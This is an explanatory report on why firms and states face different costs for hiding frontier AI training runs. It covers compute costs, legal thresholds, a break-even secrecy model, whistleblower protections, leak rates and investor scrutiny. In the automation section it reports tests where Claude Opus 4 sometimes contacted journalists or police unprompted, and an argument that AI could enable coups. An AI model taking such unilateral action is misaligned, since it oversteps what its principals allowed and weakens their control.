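# Why private AI firms and states face different costs for secretly training frontier models

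## What secret training means and how its extra cost is measured

Secret training means carrying out a large AI training run that a regulator, a treaty partner or the public is entitled to know about but does not. Many proposals for governing AI limit training because the largest runs need equipment that outsiders might be able to count. These limits work only if breaking them in secret costs more than it is worth, and the costs differ for private companies and states. A private company depends on staff, investors, auditors, suppliers and customers, any of whom may notice or object. A state can fund itself and classify its work, but other states spy on it and can respond with sanctions or force.

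There seems to be no published estimate of how much extra a firm or a state would pay to keep a training run hidden before giving up. The answer depends partly on rules that governments have not yet made, since no treaty in force limits the computing power that anyone may use for training.

### What a frontier training run needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To train one, a developer runs software that uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters, the hundreds of billions or more of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, lists the run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that training compute, the total number of operations in a run, has grown roughly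 fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and developers seldom publish these figures, so the true maximum is probably higher.

Training computations run on specialised chips. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 989 trillion operations a second. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, describes a cluster of 100,000 AI chips as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. Such a cluster requires three to five billion dollars of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of grid power.

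Bigger sites cost more in proportion. A one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spread over the life of the equipment, Epoch AI makes that $8.5 million per megawatt per year for a typical American site, though the answer depends heavily on how long the servers last: about $7 billion a year for the whole gigawatt if they last seven years, and $13 billion if they last three. Electricity is a small part of the bill. In an older breakdown by Epoch AI, covering models such as GPT-4, hardware made up 47–67% of development cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. (A cheap input can still be a conspicuous one, and 150 megawatts is a lot to ask of a grid.)

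Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its total operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the rental price. They assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed during the main stage of training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes 80 to 190 million chip-hours and costs $120 million to $560 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish it in five to eleven weeks. Denain and Wu chose the speed range for the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips, so a well-equipped American developer would probably pay closer to the low end of the cost range.

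A run the size of Grok 4 would cost five times as much, or $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots Epoch AI's own estimates up to July 2026, and the costliest run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Those estimates count energy and wear on the hardware, not rental prices, and they cover only some models. A reasonable rough estimate for a frontier run in late 2026 is $1 billion, though it could be off by perhaps a factor of three either way.

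That is the price of the final run, which produces the finished model. Developers spend much more on earlier experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. Spending has since grown. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use.

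An actor that needs to hide only the final training run has to conceal spending of hundreds of millions of dollars, or a billion or two, while hiding the whole programme means concealing perhaps ten times as much. A follower might shrink the programme by learning from the leaders and skipping some experiments, but Denain and Wu find the evidence inconclusive because MiniMax fits this explanation and Z.ai does not.

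### Confidential, undeclared and forbidden runs

Most AI training is secret in the everyday sense. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had to disclose their finances to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Such secrecy is ordinary commercial confidentiality, which falls outside the definition of secret training. It is lawful, nobody outside the company has a right to the information, and the company would in any case pay for the locks and non-disclosure agreements that protect it.

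If a developer fails to make a declaration that a law requires, however, the run itself may be legal, and the developer breaks the law only by not reporting it. The developer can usually fix this easily by filing the report.

A firm or state cannot disclose a training run that breaks a licence rule or a treaty limit without having to stop it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, count training as unauthorised if it exceeds an agreed number of operations or is done without a required licence. They also count data centres that exceed an agreed size as a separate violation, so a state could be in breach before it had trained anything.

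The same training run can fall under any of the three descriptions, depending on the law in force. A Californian company that trained a model with 3×10^26 operations in the spring of 2025 without telling the state government was keeping a trade secret. A year later, the company would have had reporting duties under state law for the same run. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would make the run illegal even if the company reported it.

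It also matters where the run takes place. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish undeclared use of a data centre that inspectors know about from use of a data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, that they do not. At a known site the actor already has the chips, the power and the building, and the extra cost lies mainly in the people and records that might give the run away. A hidden site needs all of its own equipment. There the actor has to find three to five billion dollars for a cluster that an open developer could rent for a couple of months at a small fraction of the price. If the hardware had no other use afterwards, the extra cost of a $250 million run would start at more than ten times the open price. Reuse brings that down, so the true extra cost depends on what else the owner can do with the machines. (Whether a site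 of that size would stay hidden is a separate question: *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult but does not rule it out.)

### Existing duties and proposed limits

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare a training run. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets that threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may therefore have to give notice before training ends. But the duty applies to models placed on the European market, so a company that kept a model to itself could argue that it had no duty to notify.

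California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies above a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six duties. They apply to anyone who has trained such a model or started to, with heavier duties for large developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. None requires a developer to announce a training run before it begins. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A large developer that secretly trained a model and used it only in-house would violate the law by leaving the model out of those summaries, and would face a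 civil penalty of up to $1 million. A smaller developer that never released its model would have less to report.

Few models reach California's threshold, but the number is rising fast. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If current trends continue, there will be about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as one in which companies disclose and government bodies check, and reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developer registration starting in November 2026 (WXXI News, 2026, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*; Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). A more direct federal rule, an executive order of October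 2023, called on companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

These laws target commercial developers and largely do not cover governments that train models for their own military or intelligence services. "Secret training" in the legal sense is therefore, at present, mostly something that companies can do.

An international limit would change that, but such limits have only been proposed. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI. Article IV bans training that uses more than 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Other training above 10^22 needs a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors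 on site. Article V requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) to be in a facility that its government has declared.

These thresholds are far below the frontier. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of 10^24 operations costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million, which many organisations could afford. The small size of the permitted cluster would hold them back. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years for 10^24. Better methods have been cutting the operations needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, so the thresholds would also have to keep falling unless the draft's research restrictions held. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

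### The break-even premium

To compare companies with states, we need a common measure of the cost of secrecy. Let C be the cost of a training run done openly, and let m, the secrecy premium, be the extra cost of doing it secretly as a share of C. If a run costs $1 billion openly and $1.5 billion secretly, m = 0.5.

Whether the premium is worth paying depends on four more quantities. V is the value to the actor of a run that nobody discovers until it has produced its benefits. The exposure probability, p, is the chance that someone discovers it before then. The exposure loss, L, is what the actor loses in that case through fines, lost business, prison, sanctions or attack. W is the value, after costs, of the best lawful alternative, such as declaring the run, training a smaller model or not training at all.

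An actor that hides pays (1 + m)C whatever happens. With probability 1 − p it collects V. With probability p it loses L and has nothing to show for its money. So it hides only if

(1 − p)V − pL − (1 + m)C > W

Moving the cost to one side gives (1 + m)C < (1 − p)V − pL − W. Dividing by C and subtracting 1 gives the break-even premium:

m* = [(1 − p)V − pL − W]/C − 1

If secrecy costs more than m*, the actor is better off obeying the law. A negative m* means the actor would not hide the run even if hiding it cost nothing extra.

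The need for secrecy also limits the premium, because an actor may be willing to pay more than it can spend unnoticed. Let B be the hideable budget, the most the actor can spend without the spending itself revealing the run. Then (1 + m)C cannot exceed B, so the premium m cannot exceed B/C − 1. The giving-up premium, the point at which the actor complies, declares the run or does not train, is the smaller of m* and B/C − 1. Chips can set a similar limit if the actor has the money for more hardware but cannot get it without attracting attention.

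### An invented example

The numbers below are made up to show how the formula behaves. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Open cost, C | 1 | 1 |
| Value if undiscovered, V | 10 | 50 |
| Best lawful alternative, W | 2 | 2 |
| Exposure probability, p | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Exposure loss, L | 20 | 30 |
| Break-even premium, m* | −8 | 23 |

For the company, the sum is 5 − 10 − 2 = −7, so m* is −8. Hiding would break even only if somebody paid the company $7 billion to do the run. For the state, the sum is 35 − 9 − 2 = 24, so m* is 23, and it would spend up to 24 times the open price. In practice, it would reach another limit first. If it could spend only $6 billion without being detected, its giving-up premium would fall from 23 to 5, and a chip shortage might lower it further.

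This gap arises because the state in the example values an undiscovered model, V, at five times what the company does. If the company had the state's V but kept its own p and L, its m* would rise to 12. The state's lower chance of exposure has little effect here, since the company's m* would still be −5 if it had the state's p and L but kept its own V. V is probably the hardest of these quantities to know.

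If secrecy adds no cost (m = 0), hiding stops being worthwhile once the exposure probability p exceeds (V − W − C)/(V + L), which is about 23% for the company and 59% for the state. Each additional ten percentage points of exposure probability lowers m* by 3 for the company and 8 for the state, because the state has more at stake.

m and p are also not really independent, because an actor can usually spend more on secrecy to lower its chance of exposure. A ten-percentage-point reduction would be worth up to $8 billion to the invented state and up to $3 billion to the company. The formula treats p as fixed, so m* is best read as the premium an actor would tolerate at a given chance of exposure.

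W is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on what a state believes about its rivals. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put the state at a disadvantage. Suppose the invented state believes that its rival is cheating and that obeying the rules alone would cost it $10 billion. W then drops from 2 to −10 and m* rises from 23 to 35, even though the training run, the detectives and the penalties are unchanged.

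m* is a ratio, so it depends on what C includes. If the state had to hide a whole $10 billion research programme instead of only a $1 billion final run, with V unchanged, its m* would fall from 23 to 1.4, though it would still be willing to spend $24 billion in total. A company's premium can be compared fairly with a state's only if both refer to the same piece of work.

### Becker's model and its weakness

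The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, who treated lawbreaking as a choice under risk in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). If an offence brings an income Y and a probability p of a punishment equivalent to losing f, its expected benefit is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the satisfaction a person gets from a given income. A person offends if this exceeds the expected benefit of legal activity.

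In Becker's version, an offender who is caught keeps the income and suffers the punishment, whereas in the formula for m*, exposure wipes out V. The formula suits a company whose regulator can keep a model off the market better than it suits a state, which may keep its model after other governments find out. If the invented state lost only L when exposed, its m* would be 38 instead of 23. The company's m* would be −3 on the same terms, so it would still decline to train secretly.

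Becker's approach suggests that governments can spend less on policing and raise fines instead, since a small chance of a huge fine deters a risk-neutral offender as well as a large chance of a modest one. This holds only partly for secret training, because discovery also takes away V. If the company's probability of exposure is halved and its loss doubled, the expected penalty pL stays at $10 billion, but m* rises from −8 to −5.5, so the larger penalty does not fully make up for the weaker detection.

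The main weakness of this model is that leaders may not calculate in this way. Nobody has a record of secret frontier runs from which to estimate p, the chance of being caught, so a confident executive or president can easily argue that it is low. Fear of a rival or concern for national prestige may decide the matter before anyone makes an estimate. The L that matters is the loss to the people making the decision, which can be much larger or smaller than the loss to the company or state. A fine falls on shareholders, while the chief executive who approved the run may worry more about prison. A head of state may be little affected by sanctions that impoverish the rest of the country.

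## Employees who report or leave

A company that secretly trains a frontier model needs the employees who train it to keep quiet. They know what the chips are running, and some of them know what the company has told its regulators. The company can pay them well and hold them to confidentiality agreements, but it cannot send them to prison for talking, as a state can when the work is classified. The law also limits what such agreements can forbid, and employees can resign and work for a competitor. The company's exposure probability p therefore depends heavily on how many people know about the run and how likely each is to talk.

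### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. He later said this was about 85% of his family's net worth. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, told a Senate hearing that departing employees who refused to sign lost all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anyone they had, the San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025.

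After journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Six of them signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

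The pressure probably worked on most departing employees, many of whom presumably signed and kept quiet. Nobody in this episode exposed a hidden training run. But a company with a secret needs everyone who knows it to stay quiet, and here a few refusals were enough to make the terms public.

Paying employees new money to stay silent would also be expensive. Two million dollars for each of 2,000 employees comes to $4 billion. On a $1 billion run, that is a secrecy premium of 4, not counting the cost of hiding chips. OpenAI's method was cheaper because the company threatened to take away equity that employees had already earned.

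### Protection in California

California's law matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and several rivals are headquartered there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code bars employers in every industry from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. They can report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

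SB 53, California's frontier AI law, adds protection for "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

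An employee's protection for reporting a secret run depends partly on whether the run breaks a law. Any employee of a large developer would be protected for reporting a model missing from the developer's risk summaries. At a smaller developer, where the secrecy might be lawful, only covered employees would be protected, and only if they had reason to fear a catastrophe.

Neither rule protects contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. Neither explicitly protects an employee who goes to the press.

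Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and report what comes through it to their directors every quarter. This would do little good if the directors had ordered the secret training run, although the Act keeps a complaint from any director it accuses. LawAI adds that companies could probably work out who had complained, and that the Act does not forbid them to try. A company must also tell covered employees about their right to report, either by a permanent notice at work or in writing every year, which is more awkward for a company with something to hide.

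National Law Review notes that covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves, whereas only the attorney general can enforce most of SB 53. The employee must show that reporting probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way regardless. This burden on the company matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and that the company said the firing was unrelated to her objection.

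A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a large developer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for providing no compensatory or punitive damages. The law leaves other state remedies open, so an employee could still seek damages under those.

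### The dispute over SB 53's amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as employees. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, made or accepted amendments that limited the new protections to covered employees. The changes came so late that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill.

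Two early supporters, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, regretted the change. The final law, SB 53, expressly preserves the right of employees outside safety roles to report violations, including violations of SB 53 itself. The San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far when it concluded that the law protects only employees in "a narrow safety role" and leaves out thousands of junior staff, freelancers and outside partners. But the critics are right that the law does not protect contractors, or ordinary employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

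Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, arguing that protecting more people would lead to more unfair use of the law against companies, and that companies had reasonable fears for their trade secrets. Wiener called it "a very bold new step" to protect reports of dangers that break no law, but the Public Press found that aviation, rail and health care workers already had such protection. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* criticizes the whistleblower provisions from the other direction, arguing that they have serious side effects and that California's general protections were already significant.

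Gandhi's worry about trade secrets applies less to reports to the government than to leaks to the press, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Extending these rules to contractors would have exposed companies to more complaints but not necessarily more publicity.

### European protection and American rewards

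The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects far more people. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act, from 2 August 2026 on the original timetable. Failing to notify the European Commission as Article 52 requires would be such a breach.

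Employees who report need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The European AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Employees may also go public if the authority fails to act, normally within three months, or if the public faces imminent danger. If the company then acts against them, it must prove it had another reason, and EU member states must provide remedies, including compensation.

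The directive helps less if the company keeps its model off the European market, because there may be no breach to report. A researcher in San Francisco could send a tip to the AI Office but would struggle to enforce the directive's protections against an American employer.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers who report securities violations 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. In 2023 it awarded one person almost $279 million. Employees who suffer retaliation after reporting to the SEC can sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

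The SEC's Rule 21F-17 also forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report breaks the rule. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the rule.

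A secret training run could lead to a securities violation if the company misled investors about how it spent their money, though the run itself is not one. The reward for reporting the violation might then be worth more than an employee's equity. Ten per cent of a $100 million penalty is $10 million, five times what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding whistleblowers works. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may explain some of this large gap.

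### The pending federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the United States. They could report breaches of federal law connected with AI, security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The threshold for reporting such a danger is much lower than California's 50 casualties.

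Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the federal attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager. Those who faced retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if they had no final decision within 180 days. If they won, they would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force workers into arbitration first.

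The bill would still leave a gap in protection for employees who report secret training. No federal law requires developers to declare training runs, so an employee who reported a breach of California's law would have to rely on the bill's clause about substantial and specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no cash rewards. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add a ban on gagging modelled on Rule 21F-17 and to protect people who go public when other channels have failed.

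The Senate Judiciary Committee reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had endorsed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it is still pending, according to Legal 500.

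Congress might also replace some of the protection that California already provides. A package of House bills would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the package's authors (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear how much of SB 53's protection for employees would survive.

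Even a good law cannot guarantee a whistleblower another job. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested a colleague's dismissal, told an interviewer in 2023 that she had been terrified she would never work in technology again.

### Staff who change jobs

An employee can endanger a secret just by changing jobs. Since 1872, California has voided most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can leave one AI company and immediately join another. Trade secret law still applies, but the new employer can learn something from the skills the researcher has gained and the subjects the researcher avoids discussing.

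SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its staff over two years and Anthropic 80%. At those rates, a team of 2,000 would lose 400 to 660 people during a two-year secret project. A company could pay more to keep them, or move the work to a place that allows non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had some of its British staff under non-competes of up to a year. But these clauses only delay people from joining a rival. Employees can still resign and speak publicly. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

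Outsiders can also notice a secret team because its members stop publishing and speaking at conferences, and the company may recruit specialists whom its public products do not seem to need. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue today, because leading AI companies already publish little about how they train their best models.

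### A model of leaks

Suppose that N people know about a secret run, and that each of them leaks at a rate r per year, independently of the others. Over t years the expected number of leaks is rNt. The chance of no leak at all is exp(−rNt), so the chance of at least one is

p = 1 − exp(−rNt)

If a project employs 2,000 people for two years, a rate of one leak per 10,000 person-years (r = 0.0001) gives a probability of at least one leak (p) of about 33%. A rate of four leaks per million person-years (r = 0.000004) gives about 1.6%.

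This difference is enough to change a company's decision. For the invented company in the earlier example, the break-even premium m* is 7 − 30p. If leaks were the only way the run could be discovered, m* would be about −3 at the higher rate, and the company would obey the law. At the lower rate, m* would be about 6.5, and the company would pay several times the open price to hide the run.

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, derived a rate near the lower figure in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret, and he used three real secrets that insiders had exposed:

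- PRISM, the surveillance programme of the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed. Grimes allowed for up to 30,000 people over about six years.
- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He allowed for up to 6,700 people over 25 years.
- Faulty forensic work at the FBI, with about 500 people over six years.

Grimes's figures match the leak rate at which each secret had a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. That rate is about four leaks per million person-years for both PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 245 for the FBI case, sixty times as high. Grimes used the lowest rate so that his test would favour the conspirators.

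The main objection is that he counted only secrets that came out. Including those that never did would lower the rate, but nobody knows how many there are. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light.

His head counts bias the result in the other direction. He counts 30,000 people for PRISM, which is roughly the NSA's whole workforce, and most of them probably knew nothing about the program. If only 1,000 knew, the same calculation gives about 115 leaks per million person-years, close to the higher rate. Tuskegee is also an odd case because the researchers published their results in medical journals for decades.

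Leaks are also correlated, because people on the same team share a boss, grievances and often a view of whether the work is right. Suppose half of all secret teams are unhappy and leak at a rate of 0.001 per person-year, while the other half never leak. The average rate is 0.0005, for which the formula gives a team of 2,000 people an 86% chance of exposure over two years. The true chance is 49%, because all the leaks come from the unhappy teams, and further leaks from a team that is already exposed make no difference.

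Companies probably have higher leak rates than Grimes's government programmes. Their staff have not passed security vetting and do not risk prison under secrecy laws, and many AI researchers have strong views about the dangers of their work. Ordinary confidential projects at AI companies leak often. In November 2023, for example, Reuters reported on an unreleased OpenAI project known as Q*, citing people familiar with the matter. One such leak a year from a company of 1,000 people would mean r = 0.001. At that rate, a team of 2,000 would have a 98% chance of a leak within two years. This is a rough guess from a few visible cases. Staff might guard an illegal run more carefully than a product, and a rumour in the press may not be enough for a regulator to act on.

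### Tips in fraud cases

Surveys of fraud also suggest that insiders help expose it. For its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 1,921 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of them, compared with 14% for internal audits, the next most common method. Just over half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months before it was discovered, longer than the main computation of many training runs.

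These figures probably overstate how likely employees would be to report a secret run, because they would be accusing the company of breaking the law rather than helping it catch a thieving colleague. The frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied in 2010 are a closer match because the accused were companies or their executives. Employees exposed only about 17% of those frauds. Neither study measures the share of all secrets that employees expose, since both count only cases that someone discovered.

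### Automated research and smaller teams

The number of people who work on a frontier model varies widely. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 contributors, while the Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 for its V3 model in late 2024. Many contributors know only their own part of the work, so fewer would need to know that a run was illegal. If AI systems take over more of the programming and experiments, the number could fall much further.

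The table shows the chance of at least one leak over two years at Grimes's lowest rate, the higher rate from the example above, and his FBI rate.

| People who know, N | r = 0.000004 | r = 0.0001 | r = 0.000245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.6% | 33% | 62% |
| 200 | 0.16% | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Cutting the team from 2,000 people to 50 lowers the middle figure from 33% to 1%. The invented company's m* rises from about −3 to 6.7, again if leaks are the only danger. The real effect could be larger, because a company that needs only 50 people can choose the most loyal and pay each far more. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) similarly argues that people who want to seize political power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems that do the work instead would remove that check.

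Automation probably weakens this barrier, and more so for companies than for states, which can already punish leaks from classified work. But it could also expose secret training in new ways, because AI systems that do research leave logs, and some have tried to report wrongdoing. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or law enforcement when it was given evidence of serious misconduct and told to act boldly. A company could train its models not to do this, but the people who did that training might question the reason for it.

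Even if the team were small, colleagues outside it could also notice the run. Researchers at AI companies compete for chips, and a run that used 100,000 of them for several weeks would leave less capacity for other researchers, who would want to know why.

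## Investors, auditors, suppliers and customers

A frontier developer usually trains with investors' money, often on another company's machines, and sells the finished model to other businesses. These outsiders all see some of what it does, and their chance of noticing a secret run depends on how the company carries it out. If the run uses computing capacity the company already has, the company may only need to misdescribe the work. Using a hidden site is much harder because the company has to explain several billion dollars of equipment.

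### Investors and lenders

Before large investors pay, their lawyers and accountants carry out due diligence on the company's accounts, budgets and main contracts. Investors usually also want a written promise that the company obeys the law, so a company with an illegal training run would have to lie to them. At an AI developer, much of the due diligence concerns compute, which made up about half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, according to figures in International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*

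Investors have most influence when a company needs money, and Anthropic has plenty. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A $1 billion run would take less than 1% of that. The seven co-founders also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders could not outvote them even if they became suspicious. (A trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, and those directors might object if they found out.)

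OpenAI is in a weaker position. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Investors who can refuse to invest can demand more information, but they may not ask about individual training runs. They want to know whether the compute budget will pay off, and they might consider a secret run that produced a better model a good use of money.

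### Stock-market listings

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish far more about itself. Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026, made the statement public on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft, PitchBook (2026) reported. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) that the company would be ready to list in 2027, and it is now aiming for the first half of that year. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, listed in June 2026.

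SEC staff read the confidential drafts and can ask a company to explain its accounting, support its claims or say more about its risks and contracts. These requests can take a long time to produce results. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version. Investors saw the total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November, 17 days before trading began.

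Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed the main stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It had a reason to tell investors, because such delays could reduce its revenue. A company hiding an illegal run would have every reason to leave it out, and SEC staff are unlikely to ask about a run they have never heard of. The SEC also does not vouch for what companies publish. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

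Other companies' filings also contain information about a developer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report, which describes a credit facility for Anthropic that opens in stages as Amazon delivers compute. A journalist or rival who compares such figures with the developer's own could find a large purchase that the developer had left out, but could not tell from them how the chips were being used.

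### Financial audits and materiality

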